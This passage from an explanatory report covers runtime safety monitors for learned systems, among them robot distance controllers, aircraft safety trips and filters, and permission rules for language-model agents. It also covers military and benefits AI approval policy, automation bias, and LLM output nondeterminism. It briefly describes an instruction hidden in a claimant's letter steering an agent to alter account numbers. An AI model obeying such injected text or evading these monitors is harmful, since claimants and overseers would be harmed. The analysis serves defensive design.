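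| Speed of the arm | Person's movement | Arm's movement | Allowance | Distance required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 0.95 m | 1.26 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.95 m | 1.84 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.80 m | 0.95 m | 2.87 m |

If the planner commands 2 metres per second when the scanner measures a person 2.5 metres away, the controller blocks the command, because that speed requires a distance of 2.87 metres. At 2.5 metres, it allows just under 1.7 metres per second. If the arm is already moving at 2 metres per second when a person comes within 2.87 metres, the controller brakes. These limits don't depend on the planner, so it can be a neural network that nobody understands, and the manufacturer can retrain it every night. Fitting a heavier tool requires a new calculation if the arm then takes longer to stop.

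The planner's quality still affects how useful the robot is. If the planner keeps moving the arm towards the worker, the worker stays safe, but the arm will brake for much of the day.

### Safety Nets

The collision-avoidance networks that Christensen and colleagues studied at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) allow a more exact check. The fixed component is a stored list of corrections, which overrides the network only in situations where the network makes mistakes.

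The team built one Safety Net for horizontal advisories, with 40 small networks, and one for vertical advisories, with nine. It trained the networks on every situation in the original tables and tested them on the same situations. This is acceptable here because the tables contain every case the networks will be given, so the networks only need to memorise them. It would be a serious mistake with runway photographs.

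| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Situations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Share the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

With the corrections, both systems agree completely with their tables, and a worse network would too if it had a longer list of corrections. No error remains on the grid to estimate, so the developer does not need the loose statistical bounds that EASA asks for with other networks. Speed is not a problem either, because the system needs only one answer per second and each took less than 50 millionths of a second on a workstation's processor, though an aircraft's computer would be slower.

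Christensen and colleagues overstate the savings by comparing these totals with the 4 GiB or more that a system based only on tables would need. On that comparison, the horizontal Safety Net is about 860 times smaller and the vertical one about 18 times smaller. Both would fit into the 512 MB of a current flight computer. However, the 4 GiB figure is for a fuller version of ACAS X, while the Safety Nets cover simplified test systems. The original tables also store a score for every possible advisory, whereas the Safety Nets reproduce only the best one. A table storing only the best advisory for every situation, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, in both cases less than the Safety Net, and would be equally correct.

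The method could still save memory in a full-sized system. The team estimates that each part of the horizontal system would then have about 1.2 billion situations, so storing even one byte for each would exceed the flight computer's memory. More compact storage could also shrink the vertical Safety Net to about 20 MiB. But the length of the list depends on how many errors a network would make on the full problem, which the team has not shown.

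Real encounters also fall between the grid values. The horizontal grid has 41 bearings for the full circle, about nine degrees apart if evenly spaced. If another aircraft is four degrees to the right, the Safety Net rounds the bearing to zero and gives the advisory for an aircraft straight ahead. The original system combines the scores for zero and nine degrees and may choose a different turn. The proof of 100% agreement does not cover bearings between grid values, and rounding could matter most where the best advisory changes from left to right.

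Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net that did cover the space between grid values. Its developers used formal verification tools to check whole regions and stored a correction for each region where they could not prove agreement. But they did this only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach, and the networks took up at least 122 MB.

### Learned agents in fighter aircraft

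The US Air Force has tested this approach with learned agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16. The aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. The last flights included mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

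The agents could be changed this quickly because the protection did not depend on them. The X-62A has a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022, according to The Air Current. The trips confine an experiment to part of what the F-16 can do. If the aircraft crosses a limit, the trips turn off the experimental controller and it flies like a normal F-16 again (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*). The trip limits sit inside the aircraft's real limits, which gives a safety pilot room to recover.

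The safety pilots could also disengage the agent, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but an automatic limit may still have tripped, and 21 flights are far too few to estimate how often a rare failure would occur. The tests also relied on two trained people in the cockpit, whom an uncrewed aircraft would not have.

A newer safety system on the X-62A intervenes gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, calculate a margin *h* that reaches zero when the backup manoeuvre, a level turn, can only just keep the aircraft within its limits. The aircraft then receives the command

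(1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command, with *λ* = exp(−*βh*)

where *β* determines how early the system starts to intervene. If *β* is 1, the backup command has a weight of 5% at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1 and 100% at zero. The pilot feels the controls becoming less responsive instead of losing them suddenly.

In September 2024, human pilots tried to break the limits on altitude, position and g-force in 14 tests over five flights. The system passed all 14 and kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, although the g-force exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The proof of safety applies only to the team's mathematical model, which treats the aircraft as a single point, ignores wind and does not allow for this overshoot. The practical remedy is a safety margin larger than the model's errors, which engineers have to measure in flight.

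No learned agent flew the aircraft in those tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports that, in a simulation of the same aircraft, a related filter kept a neural network within its limits once researchers had tuned it. The Air Force has since flown an agent that used a live infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. It has also tested rules that stop an agent from breaking limits set by the user, according to the Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades*.

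More recent projects have moved learned agents into ordinary fighters. In July 2026, the US military research agency DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying an F-16 with an add-on kit. Engineers left the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control.

In Sweden, the German company Helsing's AI agent, Centaur, flew Saab's Gripen E in 2025. ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025) reports that on its third flight, on 3 June, it fought a simulated long-range battle against a real Gripen D. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire, according to Helsing (2025). Saab told European Security & Defence for *Saab flies Gripen E with AI* (2025) that the software ran in the aircraft's main avionics and communicated with the flight controls. Engineers could still install and change it without affecting the certification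 of the flight-critical systems, according to Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot*. The first flight came only eight weeks after integration began. This is good evidence that separating the AI from flight-critical systems speeds up development, but weaker evidence of safety, because it comes largely from the companies and covers very few flights.

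In France, Dassault has also flown two AI algorithms on its Rafale fighter, intended for the F5 version due in the 2030s, according to AirPro News' *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI On Rafale Fighter* (2026). A successful flight provides little evidence about runtime assurance unless the test also made the software fail and the aircraft recovered.

### Limiting what a language model can write and do

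A language model chooses one token at a time, so the software around it can remove forbidden tokens before each choice, a method called constrained decoding. If a form requires a date, for example, the software sets to zero the probability of every token that could not continue a valid date and rescales the others. The result always has the right format, unless the reply reaches its length limit before it is complete. When OpenAI introduced this feature in 2024, it reported that GPT-4o followed complicated formats in 93% of tests with training alone, and in 100% once constrained decoding was added.

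An answer can be in the correct format and still be wrong. In the benefit example from the first section, the model gave "refuse" a probability of 67%, "approve" 24% and "refer" 9%. An authority that wanted no automatic refusals might forbid the word "refuse". The software would then rescale the other two probabilities to total 100%, and the model would approve 73% of such claims and refer only 27% to an official, even though refusal was its most probable answer. It would be better to let the model write "refuse" and have a separate program change every refusal to a referral.

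Permission rules can be enforced outside the model. A model that acts as an agent then cannot make a payment itself. It sends a request to an ordinary program, which holds the passwords and checks the request against a list of rules. The rules might allow the agent to read the file it is working on and propose payments up to €500, but never to change a bank account number. An instruction in the prompt to leave account numbers alone is much weaker, because the model may misunderstand it or follow a contrary instruction hidden in a claimant's letter. The external rule blocks the change whatever the model writes, provided the model has no other route to the database.

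### Checking answers against a written policy

Automated reasoning checks are meant to catch false statements about what a written policy implies, which rules about formats and payments cannot do. A language model translates the policy into logical rules, and people review them. One rule might be that a person qualifies only if their savings are below €10,000. If a chatbot then writes "You have €12,000 in savings, so you qualify," a language model translates the sentence into two claims in the same terms, that savings are €12,000 and that the person qualifies. A solver finds that together these claims contradict the rule, and the software blocks the answer or returns it to the chatbot for correction.

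The solver applies the rules consistently, but both translations can be wrong. If a couple has €12,000 between them, the model might record it as one person's savings. The software can translate the sentence several times and give no verdict if the results differ, but this does not catch a mistake that every translation contains.

Amazon, which sells a service of this kind, advertises an accuracy of up to 99%. Its researchers reported in 2025 that a version with repeated translations reached more than 99% soundness, meaning it very rarely approved a statement that did not follow from the policy. Both figures come from the company's own benchmarks, and results could be worse for a complicated benefits law. Even if the check misses only 1% of wrong drafts, an authority that sends a million letters a year and gets 5% of the drafts wrong would still send 500 wrong letters.

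Engineers can calculate the limits of the robot's distance monitor because it uses a measurement and a formula. But the policy check has a learned model inside the component that is supposed to be trusted, so engineers have to measure its error rate as they would for any other model.

### Is the harness more important than the model?

Thales argues in *The harness, not the model* that armed forces have plenty of impressive AI but little that they can use in operations. It thinks the decisive difference is the "harness", which includes controls on what the model may do, trusted data, security, human oversight, monitoring and a way to learn from experience. Thales says the harness matters more as AI systems start to plan and act, because buyers then have to know whether they can constrain a system's behaviour and hold someone accountable for it.

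Thales sells such systems, and it does not compare a better model with a better harness. Its definition is also so broad that almost any success could count as evidence. The X-62A supports a narrower version of the claim. Its fixed safety trips made it possible to fly agents that changed from day to day, but did not make those agents good at dogfighting. Whether an organisation can risk using a model depends largely on the harness, but the model must still perform well enough to be worth using.

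### Permitted actions that are wrong

A monitor prevents only the kinds of harm its designers described. The robot can keep its distance while putting the wrong brake part into every box. A fighter can stay within all 200 limits while following the wrong aircraft. The benefits agent can pay €500 to the wrong person, because the rule allows payments of €500.

Engineers can often limit the total damage without recognising each mistake. If the rules also allow no more than €5,000 a day without an official's approval, a faulty agent can misdirect ten payments, rather than thousands, before someone looks at them.

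Designers can add more rules, but some would require the monitor to solve the same problem as the model. To check directly whether a camera image shows a runway, the monitor would itself have to recognise runways. It could instead use other information, for example by comparing the aircraft's satellite position with a map of known runways. This would catch a motorway mistaken for a runway, but not a newly closed runway still on the map. Fixed checks work best when danger is much easier to define than success, as it is for distance, speed and altitude.

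### False readings

A monitor can also rely on incorrect sensor data. If dirt on the laser scanner makes a person one metre away appear to be three metres away, the safety controller will let the arm move at full speed. If the learned planner uses the same scanner, it will use the same wrong distance, so comparing the two will not reveal the error.

F3269 requires the input manager to check all data for consistency. A compass heading of 400 degrees is impossible, and an altitude that jumps by 1,000 feet in a tenth of a second is nearly so. But a false distance of three metres is plausible, so only other evidence could expose it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues that duplicate computers offer little protection against faults they share, and recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. For example, a radar beside the laser scanner might still detect the person through the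 dirt.

The robot can stop when its two sensors disagree, but an aircraft with two different altitude readings has no such simple safe response, because a pull-up based on the wrong one could cause an accident. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues gives the example of a failed navigation system that could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore monitors the systems it depends on. If one of them has failed, it does not intervene, which leaves the pilot without its protection but avoids a crash caused by the safety system.

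Public authorities face the same problem with documents. If an employer's report wrongly gives a claimant's income as zero, a fixed rule will confirm the model's mistake unless it also uses a source without that error.

### Decisions with no safe fallback

Runtime assurance needs a backup action that is acceptable whenever the monitor rejects the model's choice. In air defence, sometimes no such action exists, because holding fire is safe if the approaching aircraft is friendly but not if it is about to attack.

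A new benefit claim is difficult for the same reason. If the authority refuses it by default, an eligible person has no money for rent. If it pays by default, an ineligible person may later have to repay money they have already spent. Waiting for an official avoids a final decision, but the claimant still goes unpaid until the official reviews the claim.

When the authority is reviewing a benefit that someone already receives, it has the better option of continuing the payments until an official decides, so a false fraud alert does no immediate harm. For new claims, the law could create a similar fallback, a provisional payment that people do not have to return. If 2,000 unclear claims a month led to payments of €400 each, and 10% of them went to people who proved ineligible, those payments would cost €80,000 a month. The monitor would be easy to program, but the legislature would have to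 accept that cost.

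## The case for accepting measured error under a responsible official

A legislature that allows unclear claims to be paid provisionally has decided that some wrong payments do less harm than leaving eligible people without money. Many military planners and administrators would apply the same reasoning to AI. They would measure how often a system errs, give the figure to an official who has the authority to refuse, and use the system if that official accepts the risk in writing. The model would not have to be deterministic, explainable or proven correct.

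### What waiting costs

This view starts from the grave errors that people already make. In July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, while the ship's computers correctly recorded that it was climbing. Errors are also common in administrative work. In the 2024 fiscal year, American states' overpayments and underpayments of food assistance came to almost 11% of the benefits paid, partly because of recipients' own mistakes.

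Delay also does harm, and a commander can sometimes estimate how much. Suppose gunners at a base stop 80 of every 100 attacking drones, a new AI system stops 90, and six more months of development would raise that to 92. If 100 drones attack each month, waiting lets 60 more through than using the system now. The improved version then stops only two more drones a month, so it would take 30 months to make up the loss. The developers could also have improved the first version while it was in use.

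The calculation is reliable only if the figure of 90 was measured against drones like the enemy's. It also leaves out the friendly aircraft that the system might shoot down, and a commander needs to know that error rate as well as the one for enemy drones before accepting either.

### Who signs what in the UK

The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, turns this view into policy. Its central rule is that confidence in a system must be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it", so a program that recognises targets needs far stronger evidence than one that sorts job applications for a clerk. The policy sets no maximum error rate. Risk owners, the people who answer for the harm a system might do, continue to judge whether the evidence is adequate while the system is in use. In a fast-changing operation they may have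 to decide under considerable uncertainty, and they must then understand that uncertainty and explain the risks to everyone involved in operating the system.

The Ministry of Defence accepts that engineers may be unable to explain an individual decision by an AI system, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. It also accepts that a system can err within its operational design domain, so projects must limit what the system can do, for example by area, time or function. If AI replaces a person or an older program, the project may aim for performance that is "globally at least equivalent". That is a sensible target, but an overall figure can hide a new weakness. A mine detector may match the previous team by finding 95 mines in 100, but it is more dangerous if the five it misses are always the same type and the enemy finds out.

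The level of approval depends on the ethical risk, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity.

| Decision | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Approve a use with critical or severe risk | The Second Permanent Secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
| Approve a use with major risk | A department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Approve a use with moderate or minor risk | The top-level organisation concerned, which may delegate the decision |
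| Confirm each year that AI use is ethical, with auditable evidence | The executive board of each top-level organisation |
| Accept the risk when a system passes from developers to users | The receiving organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer |

Cases involving AI in weapons, or novel or contentious uses of AI, also go to the ministry's AI policy unit. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

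The table's weakness is that officials rate the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. A project might list "an operator checks every target" as a safeguard, and so lower its rating from severe to moderate. A more junior official would then approve the system, even though nobody may have measured how well the operator performs that check.

The ministry calls the policy an "aiming point" because many of the tools it depends on are still in development. Project teams that cannot yet comply must understand the risk and plan how they will comply. Each major defence organisation has at least appointed its senior officer, according to UK Defence Journal, and the ministry's Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying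 the policy. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) criticises secrecy, weak safeguards and the ministry's reliance on contractors. Secrecy is a particular problem for this approach because outsiders cannot judge an official's decision to accept a risk if they don't know the decision was made.

### American rules on autonomous weapons

The United States has a narrower but more detailed policy for weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgement by choosing the area, the period and the type of target, and then let the weapon select individual targets. People often misread the policy as requiring a person to approve every shot. In 2021, a colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements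 publicly made that mistake about the previous version, and the think tank CSIS corrected him in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

Developers must test such a weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request input from an operator. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces receive it.

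| Official | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary for Policy | Yes | Yes |
| Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Yes | Yes |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Yes | No |
| Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | No | Yes |

A substantial change to the algorithm, the mission, the targets or the expected enemy countermeasures requires both approvals again. The main exemption from both approvals is for operator-supervised defences that protect bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, provided that they fire at equipment and not at people. It covers the situations in which delay would do the most harm.

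Like the British policy, the directive sets no acceptable error rate. Testing has to give "sufficient confidence", and the three officials decide what is sufficient. The public cannot easily check their decisions. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon repeatedly refused to say which weapons had gone through the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to accountability and other concerns.

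The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. Software that combines sensor data and recommends targets to a person can therefore go without the senior review, although its errors may kill just as many people. CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the armed forces should treat such software as a weapon system in its own right. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also wants updated definitions. Until the definitions change, the main protection against a wrong recommendation is the person who receives it.

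### How the Pentagon's 2026 policy treats testing

In January 2026, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) issued three memoranda that put AI adoption on a wartime schedule. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains them for contractors. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that barriers in testing, contracting and permission to operate software were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI delivery, unless a statute imposes it, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

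Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive the directive's reviews too. Outsiders would have trouble finding out if it had, because the Pentagon is silent about the reviews. Congress could protect a requirement by putting it into law. In July, a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

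The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, keeps rigorous testing as a duty and calls for AI that people can monitor and correct. It holds commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use, and gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods. It also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. As of early December, no new text appears to be public, so the January 2023 version remains the latest available. There are also no recent audit findings on how the new policy works. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) only announces that an evaluation has begun.

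The pressure for speed is growing. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to be ready for initial operations by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Hegseth has also issued guidance to shorten approvals for counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

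Supporters of measured error can agree to count delay as a risk, since the drone example does the same. But the drone calculation needs a test result, and a policy that treats testing as an obstacle makes such results harder to get. The policy also leaves the official who signs less free to refuse, because that official may have to justify every further test to a board that exists to remove barriers.

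### Automation bias

The usual safeguard in both countries is a person who reviews the machine's output. That person may have automation bias, a tendency to rely on a machine's answer instead of checking it. Reviewers with this bias overlook problems that the machine did not report and follow its wrong advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students performed a simulated flying task. Students with ordinary instruments missed 3% of the events they had to respond to. Students who also had a computer aid missed 41% of the events the aid failed to report. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, although their instruments showed it was wrong.

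Errors can be fatal when operators have little time to decide. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system classified the Tornado as a missile, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system operated largely automatically and that the US Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

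Reviewers miss a model's errors partly through carelessness and partly because people are bad at noticing rare things. A more accurate model can therefore make its reviewer less effective. If a model is right 98% of the time, even a conscientious reviewer will find nothing wrong in 49 checks out of 50. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images for particular objects. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

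### Experiments with soldiers' tasks, factory inspection and official decisions

In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how much people rely on AI when deciding whether to kill, in two experiments with 558 participants. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of them and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, most participants changed their answers, and accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The participants were not soldiers and nobody's life was at stake, so the exact figures may not apply to a command post. But the experiments show that random advice can easily lead people to abandon a correct judgement when they are unsure.

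Training might help, but an army that gives its operators a one-day introduction to AI could make them more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

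Evidence from industry is more encouraging. Julian Senoner and colleagues had workers in an electronics factory make 9,600 judgements about whether products were defective. Some workers saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that had most influenced it. The heat maps improved accuracy by 7.7 percentage points. They probably helped because a worker can look at the highlighted solder joint and see whether anything is wrong with it, but an official who receives a fraud score for a benefit claim has nothing comparable to inspect.

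Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after giving them suggestions they believed came from an AI.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

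Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran the best-known experiments in public administration, in the Netherlands, with samples of 605, 904 and 1,345 people. The third sample consisted of civil servants. They found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. This is evidence that people do not defer to machines in particular, but it does not show that officials catch errors, since they may defer too much to both. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made them alert to discrimination.

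### What a reviewer leaves behind after a year

Consider an official who reviews 200 recommendations a day, of which 2% are wrong, and who catches 60% of the errors. Over 250 working days, that gives:

- 200 × 250 = 50,000 recommendations
- 50,000 × 0.02 = 1,000 wrong recommendations
- 1,000 × 0.6 = 600 errors caught
- 1,000 − 600 = 400 errors that take effect

The official has less than two and a half minutes for each file in an eight-hour day, so 60% may be optimistic. The calculation also assumes that the official never overrules a correct recommendation. Overruling just 1% of the 49,000 correct recommendations would add 490 errors, for a total of 890. At a little over 1.2%, the review adds more errors than it removes.

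Halving the model's errors may not halve the errors that take effect, because an official who sees fewer errors may catch a smaller share of them. Suppose the model's error rate falls by half, to 1%, and the official, who now sees only two errors a day, catches 40% of them. The number of errors that take effect then falls by only a quarter, from 400 to 300.

An authority that relies on a reviewer therefore has to measure the reviewer as well as the model. Airport security services do this by adding fake weapons to the X-ray images their staff examine. A benefits office could add invented files with known mistakes and count how many its officials find. It could also make officials record their own view before they see the model's output. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs of this kind reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did.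 Participants liked the most effective designs least, and managers who want files processed quickly will probably dislike them too.

### Are people any better?

An AI system should be compared with the officials who would otherwise decide, although opponents of measured error sometimes compare it with a perfect official. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about people with those of statistical formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were clearly better in a third to almost half of the studies, and the experts in 6% to 16%.

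Results in government are mixed. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used past cases from New York City to simulate letting a learned model, instead of judges, decide which defendants to release before trial. They calculated that the model could have reduced crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 25% without jailing more people. In a randomised experiment in Wisconsin, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing a judge defendants' risk scores did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that decisions based on the algorithm alone would have been worse. Amsterdam abandoned a model for selecting welfare applications for investigation after a pilot in which it did no better than caseworkers.

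Combining a person with a machine also does not necessarily combine their strengths. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 106 experiments in 2024 and found that the combination performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, particularly on decision-making tasks. Adding an official as a reviewer can reduce accuracy if the model is clearly more accurate, as can giving the model's advice to an official who is more accurate than the model.

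These findings support measuring errors more strongly than they support using AI. An authority cannot assume from results elsewhere that its model is more accurate than its staff, or less accurate. It has to give both the same files and compare their errors, including which people the errors affect. If a model and an official each wrongly refuse 2% of claims, they are not equally good when the official's mistakes are scattered and the model's all affect people with irregular wages.

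### Who bears the error

Accepting a measured error makes most sense when the person who signs off on it shares the danger and learns quickly from mistakes. A commander who sends an unreliable drone on a mission may lose the mission, or the commander's own life. Soldiers in a volunteer army have not agreed to each risk, but they have accepted that officers will take risks with their lives. The commander also sees the results and can withdraw the drone the next day.

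The official who signs for a benefits system loses no income if it is wrong and may never hear of the mistake, while the claimants who lose money never agreed to accept its errors. Suppose the 400 remaining errors are all wrongful refusals of €500 a month, and each takes four months to correct. Claimants then go without €800,000. A second reviewer who cost €60,000 a year and caught half of those errors would save claimants €400,000, but the authority's budget would show only the reviewer's cost. An honest official who considers only that budget will accept an error rate that is far too high.

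Robodebt shows that measuring an error rate does not protect people by itself, since the department went ahead despite the results of its own pilot. The names of the senior people who made the decision were known, but the claimants had no way to stop it.

Lack of consent cannot rule out every risk, because governments regularly impose risks on people, such as when they approve medicines with rare side effects or set speed limits at which some people will die. They usually do so under public rules, and the people at risk can vote, sue or claim compensation. A benefits authority could meet similar conditions if the legislature set the acceptable error rate, the authority published the actual rate, and payments continued during an appeal. The authority would then bear much of the cost of its errors, which would give its officials a reason to reduce them.

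Civilians near a military target are in a worse position than claimants. The British policy requires projects to identify everyone a system could affect, including civilians and the targets themselves, and to assess how it might harm them. But civilians cannot appeal, they usually cannot vote in the country that deploys the weapon, and no later payment can reverse a death. A commander's willingness to risk the mission therefore does not justify a higher risk to them, and the two risks need separate limits. The law of war already requires commanders to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, whatever error rate an official has accepted.

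## Does repeatable output make a language model safer?

An official who accepts a measured error rate expects the system to behave in service as it did in the test. Many buyers therefore want a language model to give the same output for the same input, and some treat this as a safety requirement in itself. The draft European rules for making medicines would bar critical applications from using models whose output can vary. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) calls consistency a "legal imperative" for businesses, arguing that inconsistent answers undermine fairness and compliance.

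Repeatable output makes a language model's errors easier to investigate but does not make them less frequent. People who would rather measure errors object that a model can be consistently wrong, and the evidence mostly supports them.

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) states that most lawyers, judges and clerks who use products based on language models assume the models are deterministic. The answers vary even at a temperature of zero, though the assumption sounds reasonable because that setting removes the deliberate random step.

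### How server load changes an answer

Computers round every result, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, 100 + 0.4 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and the same happens twice more, so the total is 100. If it adds the first pair and the last pair separately, it gets 100 and 0.8, and their sum of 100.8 rounds to 101. The exact answer is 101.2. Real processors keep more digits, but a language model may need billions of additions for each token, so such small differences are common.

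The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. Graphics processors work most efficiently on many requests at once, so operators group requests into batches. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with a sum of four numbers on a processor with two cores. If a request is alone, the kernel (the small program that does the arithmetic) gives each core two of the numbers to keep both busy, then adds the two partial sums. If the batch contains four requests, both cores have enough work without splitting a sum, so one core adds all four of the request's numbers from left to right. In the three-digit example, the same request would get 101 on a quiet server and 100 on a busy one.

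*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) attributes the variation in a language model's output mainly to a lack of batch invariance, which means that the result for one request can change with the size of the batch it is processed in. The popular explanation, that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, is not the main cause. The kernels that run the model normally add numbers in a fixed order for a given batch size, so a server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give exactly the same results. But each user controls only one of those requests, so to the user the output seems to vary at random.

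The rounding differences are tiny, and the same token usually keeps the highest score. But if "refuse" scores 2.00001 and "approve" scores 2.00000, a shift of 0.00002 can reverse their order. The model then writes the other word, and the rest of its answer builds on that word. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers to 350 requests run one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens but diverged quickly after the first difference.

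### Eighty answers to one question

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

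Queens is part of New York City, so both birthplaces are correct and this first difference would not have misled anyone. On a benefit claim, the same mechanism could turn "eligible" into "not eligible", but only when the scores were nearly level. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives some evidence of how narrow that range of scores can be. In the study, Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each of a few fixed answers, judged the same material five times. About 3% of its verdicts on one test set changed at least once, and in every such case its average probability was within 0.1 of an even split.

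### What determinism costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they cannot always divide the work in the fastest way. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after one improvement. Gond and colleagues found that the deterministic mode of SGLang, a popular program for running language models, processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on large jobs. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, a competing program.

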